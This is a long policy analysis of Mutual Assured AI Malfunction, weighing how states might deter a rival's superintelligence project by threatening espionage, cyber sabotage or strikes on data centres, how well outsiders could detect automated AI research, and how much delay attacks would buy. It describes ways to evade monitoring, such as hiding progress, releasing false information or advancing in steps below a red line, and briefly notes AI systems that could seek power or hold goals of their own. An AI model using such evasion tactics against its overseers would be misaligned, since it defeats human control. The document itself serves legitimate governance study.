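Chinese commentators responded angrily. The news site Guancha, in an article carried by 中华网 as *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, though it noted that a think-tank report is not US government policy. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons. In 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), he argued that AGI is a foundation for almost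 all future technology, like the internet, rather than a weapon. This is a good objection to treating every large data centre as a military threat, but it would not reassure a government that fears a shift in power, because a technology that improves almost all others could shift power more than a single weapon would.

The most detailed reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026). He stressed that he was writing as a private citizen and that neither country's officials discuss such a confrontation publicly. Hu argued that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region and against targets in the United States. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

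Hu said he wanted to prevent a war by making Americans afraid to consider an attack. In RAND's terms, he was trying to raise the expected cost of attacking. But his reply could also make conflict seem more inevitable to American readers, as Stokes's remarks could to Chinese readers. 蕃新聞 pointed out that the two governments were meanwhile preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, planned for the middle of that month.

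One of Hu's proposals was to hit the American mainland with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, which he thought China could easily afford. Carrying it out would be particularly dangerous because American officers tracking the missile would have about half an hour to decide how to respond, without being sure whether its warhead was nuclear.

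## Deterring a rival's superintelligence project by threatening sabotage

The threat of an attack on its data centres can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it beforehand. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that states make this threat known. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it could succeed. The paper also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening American industry, but deterrence has attracted most of the debate.

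### The strategies that MAIM would replace

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. One is to put no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters argue that restrictions would help China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI helps attackers more when it comes to biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, so they expect unrestricted AI to arm terrorists and hostile states.

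Another option is a voluntary moratorium, in which states would stop developing AI once tests showed that it had dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking. But armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to check compliance, each state would also suspect the others of continuing in secret.

The last is monopoly, meaning an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they think China would detect and resist.

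Like the moratorium, MAIM aims to hold back the most dangerous work, but it relies on the threat of sabotage instead of good faith.

### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM combines a claim about how states will behave with a claim about how they should behave. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper blurs the two, and a defender of MAIM who commented under their essay agreed that the paper could have been clearer. On this defender's reading, the descriptive claim is that states can already spy on and cripple each other's large AI projects, and have reason to do so if one pulls far ahead. The normative claim is that states should keep their projects vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

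Oscar Delaney later restated the argument for IAPS as three premises, with the United States in the lead and China making the threats:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects to prevent this. Delaney counts this premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months.
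3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

The descriptive conclusion is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. The normative conclusion is that people should try to get both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, because this is the safest likely path.

Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70%. The premise concerns only what China expects, so it could be true even if China's nuclear weapons would in fact protect the country.

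He gives the second about 60%. The main argument for it is the commitment problem, since nothing the United States promised beforehand would bind it once it was dominant. Delaney considers one possible exception, in which the United States trains its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any new AI without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself. One argument against the second outcome is that China might count on stealing American models to catch up. Another is that it would fear retaliation for an attack.

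The third premise also has an estimated probability of about 60%. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about global dominance, and China would probably offer to limit its own AI in return. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would be much more likely to escalate. American hawks might call any concession a surrender, though Washington could attribute a slowdown to its own safety concerns.

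Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But by his definition, such a delay requires only the first two premises, which gives 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. Neither figure covers successful deterrence, in which the threat keeps the United States from racing and so China never attacks.

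Whether MAIM would be desirable depends on how its risks compare with those of an unopposed American race. Suppose a safe future under American dominance is worth 100, a safe future shared with China is worth 80, and a nuclear war or an uncontrolled superintelligence is worth 0. Suppose also that the slowdown under MAIM raises the chance of making AI safe from 50% to 80%. Without any risk of war, MAIM has an expected value of 64 and the race has an expected value of 50. MAIM remains better unless its chance of causing a nuclear war exceeds about 22%. But someone who valued the shared future at 60 would prefer the race even if MAIM carried no risk of war.

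### The escalation ladder

Cold War strategists used the image of a ladder for the steps by which a crisis can grow into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe five steps for AI:

- Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival's project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
- Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly damage the project, so that the finished AI performs poorly. The model is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010.
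- Open cyberattack. The attacker disrupts a data centre or its supporting systems without trying to hide the damage.
- Kinetic attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks on data centres would probably be unnecessary.
- Wider hostilities. The attacker threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low on the ladder gives the target a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether milder measures are enough. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay says that stealing model weights could also count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

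Covert sabotage, however, is a poor way to send a warning. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might blame a software bug and start again. An attacker that wants its rival to recognise the warning has to reveal something about the attack, which makes retaliation more likely.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Stability depends largely on timing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a state's breakout time as how long it needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Its rivals have to detect the attempt and stop it within that time. If they need six weeks to notice and another four to decide and act, a state that can break out in eight weeks will succeed.

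Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the standoff from collapsing or turning into a war. States should explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on one AI project for the start of a general war. They should also build large data centres far from cities, as the United States did with many of its missile silos, which it put in thinly populated parts of the Great Plains. A physical attack would then kill fewer people and put less pressure on the victim's government to retaliate.

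States would also have to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, which can look alike from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spies alone. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing commercial or military secrets. A precedent is the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries allowed unarmed reconnaissance flights over their territory.

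In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that using threats of sabotage to demand inspections is circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It might therefore have to threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which the other side would resist as blackmail. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a gentler approach, in which states start with loosely defined limits and refine them through continuing talks. This could work between governments that already want an agreement, but it would help less with one that refuses to talk.

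The most unusual measure is an agreement not to fortify AI projects. If a state made its data centres safe from sabotage, its rivals could no longer stop it from seeking dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer deterrence to racing, warn that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threats of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

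Barnett and Scher point out that this kind of deterrence needs security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to spy on the project and sabotage it. That level of security may be hard to find, let alone maintain, particularly once criminals have AI that is good at hacking.

### The precedent of the ABM Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, as a precedent for agreeing to remain vulnerable. The treaty let each country defend only its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 the two countries agreed to keep only one site each.

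The reasoning was that a national missile shield could encourage a first strike, because it might fail against a full Soviet or American arsenal but stop the few missiles that survived a surprise attack. Each side would also have answered the other's shield by building more missiles. In MAIM, a fortified data centre would be the equivalent of the shield, because its owner could try to dominate others without fearing their response.

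The comparison is weaker in one important respect. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed, but both countries could still protect the weapons that deterred an attack by putting them in submarines or hardened silos. Under MAIM, the AI project itself would be exposed. A government that considered AI essential to its defence would find this much harder to accept, and the companies that own data centres have ordinary commercial reasons to protect them.

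Fortification could also be harder to monitor than missile defence. Missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build, so satellites could monitor compliance, and the treaty prohibited interference with those satellites. Satellites might also spot the excavation for an underground data centre, but they could not detect a company improving its network security.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against missiles from states such as North Korea. A country leaving a similar agreement on AI could use the notice period to prepare its defences, and its rivals might consider attacking before those defences were ready.

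### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work very differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Cities and armed forces | AI projects |
| Type of deterrence | Punishment | Mainly denial |
| Repetition | One retaliation is enough | Attacks may have to continue as the rival rebuilds |
| First attack | Comes from the aggressor | Comes from the state that feels threatened |
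| Visibility of a violation | Satellites and radars detect a missile launch within minutes | Progress is gradual and hard to interpret |
| Cost of acting on a false alarm | Probably a nuclear war | Anything from a spoiled training run to a war |

MAD gives both sides a reason to wait, since whoever attacks first still suffers retaliation, whereas MAIM gives the state that is behind a reason to attack before it is too late. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM therefore inverts the logic of MAD, in which peace depended on each side's secure ability to retaliate. The difference arises because MAIM's supporters believe the loser of the race might be unable to retaliate, so any threat against the leader has to work before the race is over.

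Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical". Most maiming attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive, as the original paper's phrase "preventive sabotage" suggests. The clarification that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation answers critics who fault it for lacking a second strike, but it also means that the long peace between nuclear powers is little evidence that MAIM would work.

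Denial also makes deterrence harder. In an early RAND commentary on MAIM, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr observed that a state which stops voluntarily loses its AI programme, much as it would through sabotage. It may therefore prefer to continue and risk sabotage. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and an attempt costs 10. If sabotage is the only threat, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 90% likely to succeed. If rivals would also punish the state after stopping it, inflicting a further loss of 50, a chance above 60% is enough to deter it. Abecassis expects this weakness of denial to push MAIM towards punishment, which he considers more likely to escalate.

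Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that continues its project. The state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose safer methods if its rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. In the example, if protection raised the cost of an attempt from 10 to 30, a chance of sabotage above 70% would be enough to deter the state without any added punishment. But protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed, so it could strengthen or weaken deterrence overall.

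Sabotage might also become harder to repeat, because each attack reveals the attacker's methods. Barnett and Scher worry that the attacker could eventually run out of ways to attack as the other side improves its defences. A nuclear deterrent doesn't have this problem, because its owner never has to use it.

Violations would be much harder to detect than nuclear tests. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Rehman recalls that after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, Western weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even with this evidence, some senior American officials refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over. He expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's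 supporters acknowledge.

A false alarm about AI could do much less harm than one about nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If his superiors had believed the report and retaliated, millions of people could have died. A mistaken cyberattack on a harmless AI project might set it back only a few weeks. But leaders are more likely to act on doubtful intelligence when a mistake seems likely to do little harm, and the victim may respond more strongly than they expect.

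Rehman still thinks the nuclear analogy has some value. Both technologies force governments to rethink what war is for, and nuclear strategy covers mutual vulnerability and escalation more thoroughly than any other field of strategy. But the bomb's effects were immediate and obvious, whereas a powerful AI might take years to change the balance of power. AI also differs from nuclear weapons because private companies lead its development and because it could have goals of its own that conflict with its owner's.

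Wildeford and Delaney check MAIM against seven features that they think made MAD work, and find three uncertain and four missing: a clear red line, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. Some of these tests don't fit MAIM well. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, so deterrence does not require attribution. Attribution would still help prevent escalation, since a victim that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it.

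### Whether the threats would exist anyway

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would commit both countries to starting a war over ambiguous evidence. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. In their view, frightened states will consider sabotage anyway, so known limits, inspections and gradual responses are better than letting each government improvise.

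This answer depends on whether states are already likely to sabotage a leading project. If they are, rules could make their behaviour less dangerous. If they are not, a government that announces MAIM creates a new threat. Delaney's figures put the chance that China attacks and causes a six-month delay at 42%, which is high enough to justify planning for sabotage but too low to treat it as inevitable. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If so, a state may never reach a point where it has to attack or accept defeat.

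Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge that MAIM is coercive, because they regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. That argument is easiest to accept when a government has openly announced such a bid. It is much harder to apply to a company that trains a more capable model to sell to customers, even if the model could also speed up AI research.

Supporters expect the standoff to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would prevent the most destabilising projects for some years, until states could move to a verifiable system. Hendrycks and colleagues envisage several countries eventually supervising a slow intelligence recursion and agreeing on how to share its benefits. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, warn that even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic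 reasons and lose control of it. They would rather use the same monitoring and ability to interrupt AI projects to prepare for a worldwide halt.

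## Whether a state could tell that a rival is close to superintelligence

A threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project works only if the threatening state can tell when to carry it out. Outsiders can observe a lot about an AI project, but most of it shows only how large the project is. They would find it much harder to learn what the models can do and how much of the research the models are doing themselves.

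### What outsiders can see

A foreign government can follow an AI project through several kinds of evidence:

- Construction. Satellite photographs show new data centres, chip factories and power plants. Infrared images can show whether a data centre is running, because its chips work and need cooling all day, which keeps the building within a narrow range of temperatures. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites probably can't tell an AI data centre from any other kind.
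- Electricity and chips. Grid data show how much power a site draws, while records of chip purchases, rentals and smuggling allow a rough count of the chips.
- People. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines what analysts can learn about AI laboratories from open sources, lists unusual hiring, departures of worried researchers and documents that laboratories expose by accident. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that the people who matter to frontier AI number only in the tens of thousands, so an intelligence service could watch many of them.
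- Products. Anyone can test a released model, and a company's revenue shows how much customers value it.

Accurate revenue figures can mislead, because the industry's total growth can speed up even if no company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises.

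Outsiders can sometimes detect that AI progress has sped up without learning why. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new technique like this may give progress a single boost, but if AI systems were doing the research, each gain would help produce the next, and a rival would have much more to fear.

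### What stays inside the laboratory

Developing new algorithms leaves almost no physical trace. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Testing the innovations at large scale is harder to hide because it takes much more compute, and developers need to do it because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

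Governments also cannot test models that a company keeps to itself. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. A rival could infer from this that a stronger model existed, but not how good it was at AI research. Employees are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would leave foreign analysts with even less evidence.

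Including unreleased models can also change the estimated speed of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. With unreleased models included, progress appears to be about 1.9 times as fast as before.

It is even harder to establish how far a company has automated its research. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to study this. Even with that data, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, METR's calculation from benchmark scores put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumed difficulty of the tasks. Staff surveys don't settle the matter either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample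 size and how the questions were framed.

Anthropic redacted most of the revealing evidence from METR's report. A spy might steal that evidence, but would then have to interpret it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, objected to MAIM in AI Frontiers in August 2025, mainly because states have poor visibility into their rivals' AI progress. He predicts two kinds of error. A state might miss a real breakthrough, for example because its spies fail to notice a powerful new model architecture, and do nothing until its rival is dominant. It might also attack because it wrongly believes a rival has made a breakthrough. In Arnold's example, the United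 States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service.

Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips and data centres, when better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, cost much less to develop than American frontier models and needed less infrastructure. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

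He also expects progress to come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and to be spread across many laboratories and sites. Finally, the spying itself could make matters worse, because a spy who copies files to judge a rival's progress may also be stealing the means to catch up, and the rival can't know which was the aim. States that fear sabotage have a reason to release false information that understates their progress, and a rival that discovers the deception will trust even accurate information less.

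American intelligence overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb and underestimated the Soviet Union's. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but in late 1944 an Allied mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for that test. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns against overestimating a rival again, and cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI.

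### How often a good alarm would be right

Suppose an intelligence agency combines all its sources into one alarm. The following numbers are invented. Each year there is a 2% chance that the rival makes a breakthrough that would soon lead to superintelligence. The alarm goes off in 90% of the years with a breakthrough and in 5% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years, the expected results are:

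| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No breakthrough | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real. The alarm is accurate in most years, but most of its alarms are false because years without a breakthrough are much more common than years with one. In a decade without a breakthrough, the alarm would still have a 40% chance of going off at least once. If two states watched each other with separate alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm in that decade would be 64%.

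A more sensitive alarm would miss fewer breakthroughs but raise more false alarms, the two errors Arnold describes. If it caught 99% of breakthroughs but went off in 20% of other years, only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

The assumed 2% yearly chance of a breakthrough matters just as much. If it were 20%, the original alarm would be right 82% of the time. Two officials could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to believe the same alarm, because one expected an intelligence explosion soon and the other did not.

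A second, independent sign as reliable as the first would raise the probability from 27% to about 87%. But satellite images, power use and chip purchases may all reflect the same new data centre, in which case the second and third signs add very little.

A government might attack even if it knew the alarm was probably false. Suppose an attack always works, brings the attacker a loss of *C* whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is real. If the chance that the alarm is real is 27%, attacking is worthwhile when *L* is more than about 3.7 times *C*. A leader who expected permanent subjugation could easily think *L* was that large, especially if *C* seemed small, as it might for a covert cyberattack.

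### Where to draw a red line

A red line is a stated limit whose crossing is meant to trigger a response. In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis says a red line is useful only if the rival can't do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the other side can monitor whether it has been crossed, and both sides can understand where it is.

Hendrycks has suggested setting the threshold for a response at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis replies that this is the last point at which anyone could react. The same systems might write ordinary software one month and design a cyberweapon against a nuclear arsenal soon afterwards.

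A state could also get past the line by "salami slicing", advancing in steps each too small to justify an attack. AI already speeds up research a little more with each generation, and a company could keep people nominally in charge so that the work never counted as fully automated.

Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, creates other difficulties. A model that is much better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so the line would have to cover a wide range of commercial models. Developers cannot reliably predict their next model's abilities, and they can make a finished model more capable through further training or better software tools. Kinniment and colleagues add that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models.

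Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The main candidates compare as follows:

| Red line | Early enough? | Measurable from outside? | Hard to evade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip production or large concentrations of chips | Yes | Mostly | Fairly, because the sites are large |
| Compute used to train one model | Yes, at first | Only as an upper limit, from the size of the data centre | No, because better algorithms need less compute |
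| Score on a test of dangerous abilities | Uncertain, because a model can improve after the test | Only for released models | No, because a company can keep its best model private |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Barely | No | No, because the share rises gradually |

A limit on training compute would need frequent revision. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a limit set at one-tenth of the dangerous amount would lose its whole safety margin in about two years.

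Limits on chips and data centres are the easiest to monitor, but they would restrict much harmless activity. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also be hard to introduce now, because a limit low enough to prevent frontier development would immediately put the largest American data centres in violation.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to apply a threshold based on automated research, even a numerical one. The company set its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In a public document in August, it said the speed-up from AI was significant, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review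 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The threshold had also just changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version among the revisions to the company's safety policy. A foreign government relying on the public statement would have thought the company was safely below the threshold.

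### Whether rough limits and spying are enough

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on loose terms such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that some terms, such as "AGI", are too vague to deter anyone.

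The power grid example supports a narrower point than the argument needs. A rival may not know how the United States would respond to a blackout, but both governments would know that a blackout had happened. A rival's progress towards superintelligence may be hidden or disputed. Uncertainty about the response can make a rival cautious, but if the facts are also unclear, a state may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Courts can apply a word like "reasonable" because they hear evidence from both sides before they decide, which a state judging a rival's AI project may not be able to do.

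Hendrycks and Khoja also expect intelligence agencies to learn a good deal about rivals' progress. These agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax. The argument is convincing for China watching the United States, where dozens of insiders will talk to a single reporter, but less so for the United States watching China. Leading Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which helps, but Arnold thinks their laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones.

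Hendrycks and Khoja say rivals would have plenty of time to act, because most projections give an intelligence recursion months to years to produce superintelligence. Several years would probably be enough, but a few months might not be, since METR took about 12 weeks to go from first access to a published assessment, with Anthropic's cooperation. If a rival's spies took as long, half of a six-month recursion would pass before its leaders had an assessment to discuss. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if recursion proves too late a trigger, states could agree on earlier lines and enforce them with inspections, but this depends on the rival's consent.

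Their general defence of MAIM, that the race itself creates these dangers, is more persuasive, because governments that must act on uncertain intelligence need mild responses ready. An alarm that is right 27% of the time, as in the worked example, justifies questioning the rival and looking for independent evidence, but falls far short of justifying bombing a data centre.

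## Whether sabotage would stop a project and whether the threat would be believed

MAIM assumes that a government would sabotage a rival's project if it correctly concluded that the rival was close to superintelligence, and that the rival, expecting this, would not race. The rival has reason to hold back only if it thinks that sabotage would do serious damage and that the government would dare to order it.

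### How much time strikes would buy

Most of the debate about MAIM has been about political will. A quantitative model published in 2026 asks instead how far physical attacks on compute would set back American and Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It has four main inputs:

- The effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software) that a developer would need to reach milestones such as superintelligence.
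- A forecast of each country's compute without an attack. China has about 14% of the world's AI compute, and the model assumes that tighter controls on its access to foreign chips will have reduced this to 9% by the time of the attack.
- A model of software progress, in which more compute also leads to better algorithms because researchers need it for experiments.
- The attack itself, including how much compute it destroys, whether it also hits the production of chips, and whether it continues.

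The delay is the difference between the dates at which the country reaches the milestone with and without the attack.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | 50–90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip production only | Most of the supply of new chips for some years | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but much less if the victim already has most of the compute it needs |
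| Medium | Both, once | A similar peak delay, but the attack still works later in the project |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

In these scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The model's creator suggests thinking of strikes as a way to gain roughly one to five years, and warns against relying on them to maintain a stalemate indefinitely.

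The model probably understates the delay because it assumes that the victim keeps building data centres on its original schedule. Private investors might refuse to fund buildings that a foreign power had started to destroy. A government could fund them instead, but organising this would take time. The model also leaves out attacks on anything other than compute.

### Why lost compute comes back so quickly

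A country can replace lost compute quickly because it is adding so much. If its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse gave for chips that run AI models, then 84% of the compute it will have in two years has yet to be built.

Let today's stock be 1, so that after *t* years it would be e^(*gt*), where *g* = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. An attack that destroys a share *f* of today's stock but leaves production alone reduces this to e^(*gt*) − *f*. If a developer needs *M* times today's stock, the attack delays it by

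ln(1 + *f*/*M*)/*g* years.

A country that lost 90% of its compute would be back to today's level in about eight months. If the country needed ten times today's stock, the attack would delay it by only about one month, because the lost compute would be 9% of what it needed.

If the attacker also destroyed 90% of all new compute, the country would always have a tenth of what it would otherwise have had. The delay would then be ln(10)/*g*, or about two and a half years, however much compute the developer needed. The same method gives the delay from losing 90% of future production while keeping today's stock:

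| Compute needed, compared with today's stock | Delay from losing 90% of today's stock | Delay from losing 90% of future production | Delay from losing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 8 months | 8 months | 30 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 22 months | 30 months |
| 10 times | 1 month | 29 months | 30 months |

These figures assume that production never recovers, so the third column is an upper limit. They still show that cutting off production works best when the rival is far from its goal. At that stage, however, a government would have little evidence that the project was dangerous, and by the time it had good evidence, the rival would already have most of the chips it needed.

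Slower growth in computing power would make attacks more effective. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. On earlier trends, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. If the same growth took ten years instead of five, computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country would need about 19 months to recover from a single 90% loss, and a continuing 90% loss would set it back by more than five years.

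Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because a developer keeps them when it loses its chips. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The continuing attack then delays the developer by about 14 months instead of 30.

But researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. In that case the attack would slow algorithmic progress too, and the delay would move back towards 30 months. That assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If AI researchers could make rapid progress with few chips, destroying chips would cause a much shorter delay.

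### Pooling what survives

A country under attack could also concentrate its remaining compute in one project. Companies normally divide the compute between them and spend much of it on serving customers. In the strike model, the government can instead give 90% of all surviving and new compute to the leading company, which uses it only for AI research. This almost cancels out the effect of the medium attack. If the attacker has hit only chip production, the leading project can even end up further ahead than it would have been without the attack. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, an alarmed Washington might pool so much compute that the leading American project sped up.

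Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's compute and uses 37% of it to serve customers, the model's starting figure. The rest goes to research and makes up about 16% of the national total. If the company's research received 90% of whatever compute survived an attack, the attack would have to destroy more than 82% of the country's compute to leave its researchers with less than before.

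*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* simplifies by assuming that a developer with a tenth of the compute cuts every use of it equally. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably cut the least useful work first, so this may overstate the slowdown. If the government pooled other AI companies' compute, those companies would lose their businesses and their customers would lose services they relied on. A government might accept those losses after a foreign attack, even if voters and courts would have blocked pooling before one.

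### Whether a delay is worth having

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis also expects covert sabotage and cyberattacks to slow a project without stopping it. Developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even the Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges vulnerable to it. AI hardware varies and belongs to many operators, so one attack is unlikely to disable all of it before somebody notices.

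Abecassis also describes tabletop exercises called *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but he had yet to see a game in which unrestricted spying, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development. He accepts that the sample is limited. He doubts that the prospect of delay alone would deter a state that expected to win global dominance.

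Sabotage that only delays a project could still be enough, because Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only until states can agree on something more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to be temporary, because progress in algorithms, chips and distributed training will eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary. They think it could give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to prepare society. But they warn that a long standoff might encourage states to train AI systems to outdo a powerful adversary, which could make those systems more likely to seek power.

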